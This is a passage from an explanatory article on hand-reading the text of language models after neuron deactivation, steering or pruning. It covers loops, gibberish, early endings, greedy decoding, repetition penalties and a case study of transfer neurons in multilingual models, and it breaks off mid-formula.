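# Reading a Language Model's Output by Hand After the Model Has Been Altered: Loops, Gibberish, Early Endings and Lost Variety

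## What is changed in the model and what readers look for

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers often alter a trained model to learn what its parts do, make it smaller or change its behaviour. Any deliberate change to a trained model's weights, layers or internal activations is called an intervention. An intervention can ruin the model's writing whether or not it has the intended effect.

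The easiest way to check an altered model is to read its output. An experimenter gives the model a few dozen prompts and compares each answer with the one the same model wrote before the change. Tezuka and Inoue (2025) read fifty texts per language this way in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, a study of how multilingual models move between languages. They reported gibberish, loops, answers that were cut short and, occasionally, a sensible answer in the wrong language.

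### How a model writes and how it stops

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes the prompt and the answer so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, a guide to a widely used software library for running such models, describes two ways for this cycle to stop. Ideally, the model produces an end token, which it learned in training to put at the end of an answer. Otherwise, the software stops at the length cap, a maximum number of tokens that the experimenter sets.

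Greedy decoding is the simplest rule for picking: take the single most probable token every time. If x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far and w is any token in the vocabulary, then

xₜ = the w for which P(w | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is largest.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, whereas sampling, the usual alternative, draws it at random according to the probabilities. Apart from small rounding effects, a model using greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a difference between two answers must come from the intervention. Tezuka and Inoue used greedy decoding to compare texts from before and after the intervention. An answer ends at the first step where the end token is the most probable choice, so an intervention that slightly shifts this one probability can stop an answer in mid-sentence or keep it from ever stopping.

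Greedy decoding can produce loops even when no one has altered the model. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* warns that long greedy outputs can become highly repetitive. In one example, a standard Mistral-7B model, stored at reduced numerical precision, is given the sentence "I am a cat." and repeats it until it reaches the length limit. A loop in an altered model therefore doesn't prove damage until someone has checked what the unaltered model does with the same prompt.

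### Three interventions

Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it. The state after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. The three models that Tezuka and Inoue studied have 32 layers each.

**Neuron deactivation** sets the activation of chosen neurons to zero while the model runs. Part of what a layer adds is a sum, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, with one term for each neuron. The activation αᵢ is a number that depends on the text, and vᵢ is a list of numbers fixed in training. Setting αᵢ to zero removes that neuron's term without changing the weights, so the experimenter can undo it at any time. Tezuka and Inoue deactivated 1,000 neurons at a time, about 0.2 per cent of the total. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel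 of LLMs*, wrecked a model with 72 billion parameters by deactivating as few as three. These counts are hard to compare because papers differ on which internal number they call a neuron.

**Activation steering** adds a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model writes:

h' = h + c·v

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, v is the direction (a list of numbers as long as h), c is the strength, and h' is the state the model continues with. The direction usually stands for a trait, such as cheerfulness or a particular persona. When c is zero nothing changes, and a negative c pushes the model away from the trait. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people mostly tune c by trial and error, and that a weak push does nothing useful while a strong one degrades the model. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a heavily steered state can drift away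 from the model's naturally occurring states, and the text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

**Pruning** removes weights, neurons or whole layers, usually so that a model needs fewer resources to run. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of the individual weights in a Qwen3-8B model, chosen by a standard scoring method called Wanda. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, removed nine of the 36 layers of a smaller Qwen model, about a quarter of its parameters. They chose layers whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as their input, reasoning that removing layers that barely change the hidden state should do the least harm. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing even one layer can sharply reduce performance in mathematics and programming, depending on the layer.

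### Why the prompts are open-ended

Tezuka and Inoue took their prompts from PolyWrite, a multilingual collection of writing tasks with no single correct answer. One task is to describe a day when gravity reverses for a few hours, and another is to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. To respond, the model must choose hundreds of tokens in a row, each depending on its earlier choices. A question about a capital city takes only one or two tokens to answer, so a model whose output degrades after the first sentence may still answer it correctly.

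Multiple-choice tests can hide even more, because in many of them the model doesn't write anything. The software puts a fixed phrase such as "ANSWER:" after the question, looks up the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. Suppose a damaged model gives B a probability of 0.002, the other three letters 0.001 each, and a stray comma 0.6. The scorer compares only the letters and records B, which may be the correct answer. If the same model generated text greedily, it would begin with the comma.

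*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) draws the same distinction for pruned models. Non-generative tasks typically depend only on the first step, whereas in longer writing, errors from earlier steps carry over into later ones. A pruned model can therefore keep its multiple-choice score even when it can no longer write a paragraph, as both Wen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found. Similarly, in *Steering at the Source* (2026), a standard test of instruction following did not detect the early breakdown of steered text.

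### Failure signatures

A failure signature is a pattern in the output that shows one kind of damage. The examples here are all invented responses to a request to describe how a fishing village prepares for a storm.

**Gibberish** is text that no reader can interpret, such as word salad or broken fragments.

> Harbour of the seven which lantern; rope council blue was-ing
> tide ]] mother before under the fish ledge, Tuesday of.

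**Looping** is the repetition of the same token, phrase or sentence, often until the length cap.

> The men pull the boats up the beach. The men pull the boats up the beach.
> The men pull the boats up the beach. The men pull the boats up the

**Early truncation** occurs when the model itself ends an answer before completing it. In this example, the model produced its end token after the word "by".

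> When the wind turns, the harbour master rings the bell and the crews come down.
> They start by

**Lost variety** is readable text that reuses a few sentences, phrases or words.

> The people of the village get the boats ready for the storm. The people of the village get the houses ready for the storm.
> The people of the village get the food ready for the storm. Then the people of the village wait for the storm.

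Repetition alone does not make text gibberish, since every sentence in the looping example makes sense. Looping is harder to distinguish from lost variety. The last example is dull, but it keeps adding information and reaches an end, while the loop adds nothing after its first sentence. Real outputs can be messier than invented ones. Zhang and colleagues print an excerpt from their pruned model that consists almost entirely of the word "step". An excerpt from a more heavily pruned version mixes word fragments, symbols and bits of computer code.

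It helps to count each kind of failure separately, rather than keep a single count of "bad output", because different kinds can have different causes. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) studied speech models that nobody had deliberately damaged and recorded repetition, silence and gibberish as separate failures. In two of the models, gibberish and silence began after the oldest entry had dropped out of the model's working memory, and the timing depended on the size of that memory. The onset of repetition showed no such relation.

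A fifth outcome, wrong-language output, is text in a language other than the one the prompt calls for. It may look like a failure but still be coherent. Tezuka and Inoue show a case from Mistral-7B in which an Italian prompt asks for an email to a seller who has delivered damaged goods. The unaltered model answered in Italian but wrote an apology from the seller instead of a complaint from the customer. With 1,000 neurons deactivated, it wrote the complaint, but in English. A reader who marked this answer only as "broken" would miss that its content was now right. Tezuka and Inoue had picked these neurons because they seemed to move the model's internal state towards the output language, so a change of language was close to what they expected.

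### Who ended the answer

An answer that breaks off mid-sentence may have reached the length limit in the experimenter's settings, in which case the break is not evidence about the model. The documented default limit in Hugging Face's library is 20 tokens, including the prompt, which is too short for nearly any useful answer.

The printed text often doesn't show whether the model finished its answer or was cut off. The library's examples remove special tokens, including the end token, when they convert the output to text. The experimenter has to check the last token before that conversion or save the reason for stopping. Commercial services return this reason with each answer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "end_turn" for an answer that the company's model Claude completed on its own, and Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* treats "max_tokens" as a sign that the answer was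 truncated.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish answers that finish, answers that fill the token budget with ordinary text, and answers that end in a repeating tail. The last two kinds both reach the cap, but an answer that fills the budget with ordinary text may only need a higher cap. Loops can also be invisible. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the small model DistilGPT2 writes a single sentence and then only line breaks up to the cap, which looks like a short, finished answer.

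### From broken text to claims about a component

A paired comparison looks at a model's answers to the same prompt before and after the intervention, so that faults the model already had are not blamed on the change. Wen and colleagues applied this idea strictly in their test of pruning, keeping only questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly both in writing and by multiple choice.

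A matched control is an intervention of the same size on randomly chosen parts or directions. It tests whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same harm. For steering, the control is a random direction at the same strength. Tezuka and Inoue deactivated 1,000 random neurons from the same layers as their chosen ones. On Italian factual questions that LLaMA3-8B had originally answered fairly well, the average score of 0.64 (out of 1) fell by 0.49 with the chosen neurons off and by 0.04 with the random ones off.

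It is harder to tell what the neurons do. If an intervention leaves a model unable to write a sentence, its mathematics score will collapse, but so will its scores in history and law. The fall in mathematics is then no evidence that the altered part served mathematics in particular. Reading the output is one way to check whether the model can still write.

In an extreme case, Qin and colleagues deactivated a handful of neurons in each of three models of about 70 billion parameters, and scores on seven unrelated benchmarks fell to zero. They concluded that the neurons served core language processing rather than any single task, which fits the breadth of the damage. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, consists of four-option science questions, so blind guessing would score about 25 per cent. A score of zero most likely means that the models no longer produced anything a grader could recognise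 as an answer.

The same reasoning applies to Tezuka and Inoue's claim that one group of their neurons is critical for reasoning. With that group deactivated, LLaMA3-8B's score on the Japanese version of MMLU-ProX, a multilingual reasoning test, fell from 0.20 to zero, while deactivating random neurons left it at 0.20. But the model also wrote gibberish in every language they read, so the zero could reflect a loss of reasoning or just an inability to write. A smaller drop in another model, Aya expanse-8B, is stronger evidence for the claim, though only reading the output shows this. Under the same intervention, the model's Korean text stayed close to normal, but its Korean score still fell from 0.27 to 0.19, and deactivating random neurons again made no difference.

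Gibberish does not rule out a role for the neurons in reasoning, because the test cannot measure reasoning in a model that cannot write.

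## Why greedy decoding produces loops, early endings and monotony

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, often produces dull or repetitive text in open-ended writing, even when nobody has altered the model. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times. By this count, 73.66 per cent of the greedy texts were repetitive, compared with 0.28 per cent of texts written by people and 0.22 per cent of texts sampled from the model's full probability distribution.

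### The most probable text and human text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It was 12.38 for the human texts, equivalent to choosing among about twelve equally likely tokens at each step, and 1.50 for the greedy texts. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep moving to less probable but more informative words. If that is right, always picking the most probable word will miss something essential about human writing, however good the model is.

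Greedy decoding also makes different texts resemble each other. Suppose that, in a story about a storm, a model gives the verb "prepare" a probability of 0.22, "secure" 0.20 and "tie" 0.18. Sampling will use all three across several stories, whereas greedy decoding will write "prepare" wherever these probabilities recur. On a measure of overlap between texts, where higher means more alike, the greedy texts scored 0.50 and the human texts 0.31. Some of the lost variety in an altered model's answers may therefore come from the decoding rule. An intervention reduces variety further if it makes the same few words the most probable in more contexts.

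The study also tried beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and then chooses the one with the highest overall probability. When the search kept 64 or more texts, GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL stopped right after the opening. This can happen because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every additional token lowers it. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, while each token in a 100-token continuation has a probability of 0.9. The whole continuation then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the empty answer is nearly forty times as probable. A narrow search drops the end token at the first step because too many other tokens rank above it, but a wide search keeps it.

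Greedy decoding compares single tokens and never whole texts, so it does not have this bias towards short answers.

### How repetition reinforces itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated why models get stuck in loops. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. After a single repetition, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable than in the first copy. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling. This effect, in which each repetition makes the next one more probable, is known as self-reinforcement.

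This probably happens because the model continues the pattern set by the earlier copy. After "I love oranges. I love", the word "oranges" is more probable than after "I love" alone. The effect appeared even with sentences made of random words, but it was stronger for ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such high-probability sentences, so its output is especially prone to loops.

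Identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia, a family of open research models, continue them greedily. The output fell into a repeating cycle in 82 per cent of cases. They then showed the model two copies of each repeated phrase, which led it to produce the same loop by copying. The loops that arose on their own had high probabilities from the start, whereas the probabilities of the copied loops started low and rose quickly. The two kinds also relied partly on different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A reader who finds a loop in an altered model's answer therefore can't tell from the text alone which mechanism produced it.

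### Entering a loop and staying in it

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of pruned models, separates the risk that a text enters a loop from the risk that it stays in one. The distinction matters because the second risk compounds with every step.

Suppose that, under sampling, a loop continues for another full cycle with probability ρ each time. The probability of exactly k further cycles is ρᵏ(1 − ρ), and the expected number of further cycles is

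ρ / (1 − ρ).

This gives 1 further cycle at ρ = 0.5, 9 at ρ = 0.9 and 99 at ρ = 0.99. When ρ is already near 1, a small increase turns a short repetition into a page-long loop. The formula assumes that ρ stays constant, but self-reinforcement raises it with each cycle, so real loops can last longer than the formula gives for the initial ρ.

Lee and colleagues define persistence for each token rather than each cycle. If every token of a ten-token sentence stays in the loop with probability 0.99, the whole sentence repeats with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the expected number of further cycles is only about nine. Their analysis puts an upper limit on the share of texts that a loop takes over:

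P(loop dominates the text) ≤ R · rˡ

Here R is the probability of entering a loop, r is the highest probability of staying in it for one more token, and l is the number of consecutive loop tokens needed before the text counts as repetitive. With R = 0.5 and l = 60, lowering r from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the limit from 27 per cent to 2 per cent, while halving R would only halve the limit.

Under greedy decoding, a loop continues for as long as its next token ranks first, whether that token has a probability of 0.99 or 0.40. If every token in a repeated ten-token sentence ranks first with a probability of 0.40, sampling would complete another copy about once in ten thousand attempts, while greedy decoding would complete it every time. Such a loop usually runs to the length cap because a looping model does not produce its end token. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports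 this in models that transcribe scanned documents.

Lee and colleagues had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages before and after pruning, and counted the continuations in which a repeated phrase took up a large share of the text. Pruning can remove parts of layers (width pruning) or whole layers (depth pruning).

| Share of looping texts | Intact model | After width pruning | After depth pruning |
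|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| Sampling | 5.9% | 12.4% | 15.4% |

Pruning more than doubled the rate under both rules, so the increase is not just a product of greedy decoding.

Whether a text enters a loop often depends on just a few tokens. The same study located the start of each loop in the unpruned model's texts, replaced the loop's first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under sampling. An intervention that swaps one plausible word for another at such a point could therefore start or prevent a loop without otherwise changing the model much.

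### How a small shift ends an answer

Early endings also depend on which token ranks first. Suppose that at the end of a sentence the intact model gives the end token a probability of 0.30 and the word "They" 0.32, with the rest spread over many other tokens. Greedy decoding picks "They" and the answer continues. If an intervention raises the end token to 0.34 and leaves "They" at 0.32, greedy decoding ends the answer there every time.

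Under sampling, the same intervention raises the chance of stopping from 30 to 34 per cent. Among fifty answers that reach such a point, about 17 would stop instead of 15, too small a difference to notice by reading. Under greedy decoding, all fifty would end early instead of none. This is a real failure, since users of greedy decoding would get the short answers, but it doesn't show that the intervention changed the model's internal workings much.

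Greedy decoding can also hide a large change. If the end token rises from 0.02 to 0.30 while "They" stays at 0.32, the chance of stopping under sampling grows fifteenfold, but the greedy answer stays the same. To see how close an answer came to stopping, the experimenter has to record the probability of the end token at each step.

### Training data or the trained network

Researchers disagree about why models tend to repeat themselves. Some attribute it to the training data. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) presents an early version of this view, which attributes repetition to "high-inflow" words. These words are probable after many different words, so a text easily returns to one of them and starts to repeat.

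Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how training data affects repetition. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate another one. They sorted the texts of five datasets by this measure, divided each dataset into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. The study also found that randomly hiding repeated phrases from the model's attention during training substantially reduced repetition in the output.

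Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 2, by training it further on a smaller dataset. Its repetition score fell from 47.79 to 15.08 per cent after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition. The score rose to 54.10 per cent after fine-tuning on more repetitive material made from Wikipedia. The two datasets also differ in subject and style, so the experiment with hidden phrases is cleaner evidence that repetition in the data matters.

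The other group looks for the mechanism inside the trained network. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "repetition neurons" that Hiraoka and Inui identified in 2025. Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those in the top layers push the model to copy it. They often work with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This copying helps keep a person's name the same throughout a long answer, but it becomes harmful when it outweighs all other influences on the next token.

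Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models without training any. Each run starts with two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, keeps only the latest two tokens and repeats the procedure. Zúñiga made 96 runs per model and counted how many ended with a single token repeating forever. The share was 43 per cent for Pythia-160M and 5 per cent for GPT-Neo-125M, although both are transformers of similar size trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Larger models in the two families showed the same contrast.

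This is good evidence that training data and size do not by themselves determine this property. It does not show what else does, because the two families also differ in details such as their training schedules. It also cannot refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and measured the effects. The census is far from ordinary writing because each model runs with a memory of two tokens and no prompt, and placing just nine tokens in front can change the result drastically. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges these limits and adds that nobody has established how the measure relates to repetition in generated text.

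The two accounts are compatible, since repetitive data may teach a network to copy, and the network's components then do the copying. The dispute matters less when comparing a model before and after an intervention, because switching off neurons or adding a steering vector does not change the training data. The data may explain why the intact model loops, but any additional loops must result from the change to the network.

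Pruning studies are harder to interpret when the researchers retrain the model afterwards, because the new data may also affect the output. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on Alpaca, but that dataset probably did not cause the extra loops, since it made Llama 2 less repetitive.

### What greedy decoding gains and costs

The main argument for greedy decoding is that a paired comparison needs only one answer per prompt from each version of the model. With sampling, two answers may differ by chance, so someone has to generate and read many answers to each prompt.

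Sampling can also damage a text. Holtzman and colleagues found that texts sampled from GPT-2's full probability distribution were often incoherent, which a reader could mistake for the effect of an intervention. Tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to spoil a text. Nucleus sampling, which the same paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Repetition occurred in 0.36 per cent of the texts sampled with a total of 0.95, close to the figure for human text.

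A drawback of greedy decoding is that intact models loop under it too, some more often than others. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), loops became less severe as models grew and as developers trained them on better instruction data, but they returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, is a poor subject for this kind of reading because so many of its answers may be loops even before it is altered.

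Greedy decoding produces only one of the many answers a model could give. If an intervention changes the third word, the model chooses every later word after a different beginning, and the answers from before and after the intervention may have little in common from then on. The amount of text that differs is therefore a bad measure of how much the intervention changed the model. A model can also give a bad greedy answer when it is capable of a good one, which repeated sampling sometimes finds.

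### When the same model gives two greedy answers

Even without an intervention, greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Inside a model, the order of additions can change with the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Repeating the calculation with exactly the same batch gives exactly the same result.

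The rounding errors are tiny and matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report one run that gave "know" 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The two outputs differed from that word on.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often such flips occur. They ran a small Qwen model on the same texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 per cent. At all 62 steps, the two leading tokens had probabilities within about 5 per cent of each other. Nothing changed when they repeated the run with the same batch size. At a rate of 0.19 per cent per step, about 43 per cent of 300-token answers will contain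 at least one flip if flips occur independently.

The number format greatly affects how often greedy decoding gives different answers to the same prompt. FP32 stores each number with 23 binary digits after the leading one, while the smaller formats FP16 and BF16 store 10 and 7. Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model 500 mathematics problems on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. The answers differed somewhere for more than 90 per cent of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2 per cent in FP32. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in both BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware. Switching between the two formats changed the answers to between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

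Rounding can change a model's answer without making it worse. On a set of programming tasks, 26.2 per cent of one Qwen model's answers were identical in the two formats, but in 97.6 per cent of cases both versions of the program passed or both failed. Rounding swaps one plausible token for another, so it can't explain why a model suddenly writes gibberish for every prompt. It could explain an occasional loop, because the choice between two plausible tokens can decide whether the text starts repeating.

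An experimenter can keep this noise out of a comparison by running the intact and altered models on the same hardware, with the same number format and the same batches. Running the intact model twice with different batch sizes shows how many answers change because of rounding alone. FP32 removes most of the noise but takes about twice the memory and computing time. Software that fixes the order of additions is another option, though LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. Users of commercial services usually control none of this. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts a test by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 identical greedy requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers.

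### What a repetition penalty hides

Many experimenters suppress loops with a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a penalty of 1.25 because its base models loop under plain greedy decoding even without an intervention. In the common version, the software divides the positive raw scores of used tokens by the penalty before it computes the probabilities.

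A repetition penalty makes the texts easier to read, but it can hide the damage the reader is looking for. Suppose an intervention raises the score of a loop's next token to 10, while a fresh alternative scores 9. The model loops unless a penalty is applied. A penalty of 1.25 divides the loop token's score down to 8, so the model picks the alternative and the text looks healthy. A stronger intervention might raise the loop token's score to 12, which the penalty reduces only to 9.6, and the loop reappears. In the penalised texts, looping therefore seems to begin with the stronger intervention, although the weaker one had already caused it.

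A repetition penalty can also replace loops with what looks like gibberish to a reader. It applies to useful repetition too, such as names and the word "the", and Xu and colleagues criticise methods that penalise all repetition whether or not a text needs it. As an answer grows, more of its natural next words carry a penalty, and the model may use odd substitutes for them.

A repetition penalty can also make early endings more common. The end token normally hasn't appeared in the answer yet, so its score stays the same while the scores of tokens already used fall. If the end token scores 8.5 and the penalty lowers "the" from 10 to 8, the answer stops. Some software also penalizes tokens that appear in the prompt, so if the chat format has already placed an end token there, the penalty makes stopping harder instead. Applying the same penalty to both models keeps the comparison fair, but a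 second set of answers without it is needed to show how readily each one loops.

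## A case: authors reading fifty texts per language

Tezuka and Inoue read their altered models' answers informally and also ran scored tests on the same models with some of the same neurons deactivated. We can therefore compare what they noticed while reading with what the tests measured.

### The transfer neurons hypothesis

Earlier research suggests that a multilingual model answers a Japanese prompt in three stages. The first layers convert the prompt into an internal form that depends little on its language, the middle layers work out the answer in that form, and the last layers convert the answer into Japanese. This form is close to the one the model has for English.

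Tezuka and Inoue propose that specific neurons, which they call transfer neurons, carry out the two conversions. Type-1 neurons, which they looked for in layers 1 to 20, move the hidden state into the shared space. Type-2 neurons, in layers 21 to 32, move it from there towards the output language.

To find these neurons, they averaged the hidden states of 1,000 sentences per language, which gave them a centre for each space. They then scored every neuron by how far it moved the hidden state towards the relevant centre:

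scoreᵢ = average of [cos(s + αᵢvᵢ, C) − cos(s, C)]

Here, s is the hidden state just before the layer adds its neurons' terms, and αᵢvᵢ is the term that neuron i adds. C is the centre of the shared space for Type-1 neurons and the centre of the output language's own space for Type-2 neurons. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated. Tezuka and Inoue ranked the neurons separately for each language and deactivated the top 1,000.

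The Type-1 intervention had the predicted effect inside the models. In an intact model's middle layers, the hidden states for an English sentence and its translation are much more alike than those for two unrelated sentences. Deactivating Type-1 neurons sharply reduced this difference, while deactivating 1,000 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. These measurements don't show what the model will write, so Tezuka and Inoue also read its answers.

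### How they read the texts

*EMMA-500* (2024), a paper on multilingual training, introduced PolyWrite, which has 155 prompts for 31 writing tasks and covers 240 languages. Tezuka and Inoue used the Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian versions. LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya expanse-8B answered the prompts with greedy decoding in three settings: no intervention, 1,000 Type-1 neurons deactivated, and 1,000 Type-2 neurons deactivated. Tezuka and Inoue read the answers themselves, using machine translation for every language except Japanese.

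The authors describe the sample as "50 generated texts for each language under the following settings", which leaves its size unclear. Fifty texts for each combination of language, model and setting would make 1,800. Fifty per language would make 200, or five or six for each combination. The larger number seems more likely, because a paired comparison needs answers to the same prompts in every setting. The authors do not explain in the appendix how they chose the prompts.

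### What they found

| Model | Type-1 neurons deactivated | Type-2 neurons deactivated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Gibberish in all four languages | Gibberish in many answers; some coherent answers in another language |
| Mistral-7B | Italian: much more repetition, fewer different sentences. Dutch: shorter answers, more line breaks, fewer different sentences. Japanese and Korean: slightly more repetition, structure mostly intact | Italian: more looping, less variety. Dutch: shorter, fragmented answers, often cut off. Occasional coherent answers in another language |
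| Aya expanse-8B | Italian and Dutch: normal length and repetition, less variety. Japanese: more repetition and line breaks, less fluent. Korean: close to normal, slightly less variety | Many repetitions but fewer badly broken sentences than in the other models; some coherent answers in another language or a mixture of two |

The damage from deactivating Type-1 neurons depended mainly on the model. LLaMA3-8B could no longer write in any of the languages, while Aya expanse-8B mostly wrote stable, coherent text with less variety. Mistral-7B fell in between, and its failures differed by language. Tezuka and Inoue took the repetition in Italian as a sign of looping and the short Dutch answers as a sign of fragmentation or early truncation.

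### Coherent answers in the wrong language

The most distinctive finding is that deactivating Type-2 neurons can make a model switch or mix languages. In one example, Aya expanse-8B received a Japanese prompt about the main causes of climate change and its possible effects on the environment. The intact model answered in Japanese that the main cause was greenhouse gas emissions from human activity, especially burning fossil fuels and clearing forests. With the Type-2 neurons deactivated, it named the same causes in Chinese and added that the gases raise global temperatures. In another example, it answered a Korean question about overpopulation in Korean mixed with Japanese terms.

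The hypothesis predicts this result. If the middle layers have already computed the answer, interfering with the last conversion should change the language and leave the content largely intact. General damage to the model should also harm the content.

Tezuka and Inoue add that the new language tended to be related to the language of the prompt, as when Italian prompts led to English answers and Japanese prompts to Chinese ones. Their example from LLaMA3-8B does not fit this pattern, because the altered model was asked in Japanese for an email apologising for a missed deadline and wrote it in English. English is the language closest to the shared space, so a switch to English may mean that the hidden state never left that space, but this cannot easily explain the switch to Chinese.

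*Language Arithmetics* (2025), a separate study of language-specific neurons, provides some support. It reports "fallback" mechanisms in how models select a language as researchers deactivate more and more of these neurons. It is unclear how common the switches were in Tezuka and Inoue's sample, since they write only that switches happened "in some cases", "occasionally" or "in a subset of samples".

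### The reading and the multiple-choice scores

Tezuka and Inoue also tested the models on MMLU-ProX, which has the same 11,829 questions in each language. Their testing software did not cover Italian or Dutch, so they used Japanese, Korean and French. They deactivated only Type-1 neurons in this test, with random neurons from the same layers as a control.

| Correct answers | No intervention | Random neurons deactivated | Type-1 neurons deactivated |
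|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, Japanese | 20.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B, Korean | 21.2% | 21.0% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B, French | 27.1% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, Japanese | 17.5% | 17.1% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Korean | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.5% |
| Mistral-7B, French | 24.6% | 24.6% | 14.8% |
| Aya expanse-8B, Japanese | 26.5% | 26.4% | 16.9% |
| Aya expanse-8B, Korean | 27.0% | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| Aya expanse-8B, French | 32.1% | 31.9% | 23.7% |

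The models come in the same order as in the reading, with LLaMA3-8B affected most and Aya expanse-8B least. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. The gap between Mistral-7B and Aya expanse-8B also depends on how one measures the loss. Compared with the random control, Mistral-7B lost 58 per cent of its Japanese score and Aya expanse-8B 36 per cent, but in percentage points the losses were almost equal, at 10.0 and 9.5.

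### Scores below the level of guessing

MMLU-ProX is a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, an English test. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, labelled A to J, according to *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese leaderboard for language models. Random guessing would therefore score about 10 per cent, the figure given in *MMLU-Pro*, EvalScope's guide to running the test. The true figure is slightly higher because some questions have fewer options.

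Blind guessing, with a 10 per cent chance of being right on each question, would give about 1,180 correct answers out of 11,829, and chance would rarely shift that total by more than about 65. Mistral-7B's Japanese score works out to only about 850 correct answers, and LLaMA3-8B had none in any of the test's 14 subjects. A model that had lost all its knowledge but still chose a letter each time would score higher than both, even if it always chose the same letter.

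The likely explanation, as with the zero scores that Qin and colleagues recorded, is that the scoring software could not recognise many of the answers. When a model writes out its answer, the software has to find the chosen letter in the text, and it marks the answer wrong if it finds none. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, used both a strict and a flexible rule to find the letter in answers to MMLU, an older multiple-choice test.

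A strict rule for extracting answers can give a working model a score of zero. RawthiL (2024), in *fixed mmlu generative response extraction*, proposed a correction to the software that Tezuka and Inoue later used. The software's rule for written MMLU answers did not accept phrasings such as "Correct answer is (B)", and many models got zero accuracy as a result. The correction concerned MMLU rather than MMLU-ProX, and Tezuka and Inoue's intact models received normal scores. Still, an intervention that only changed how a model phrased its answers could lower its score in the same way.

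The overall score is a product of two quantities:

score = u · a

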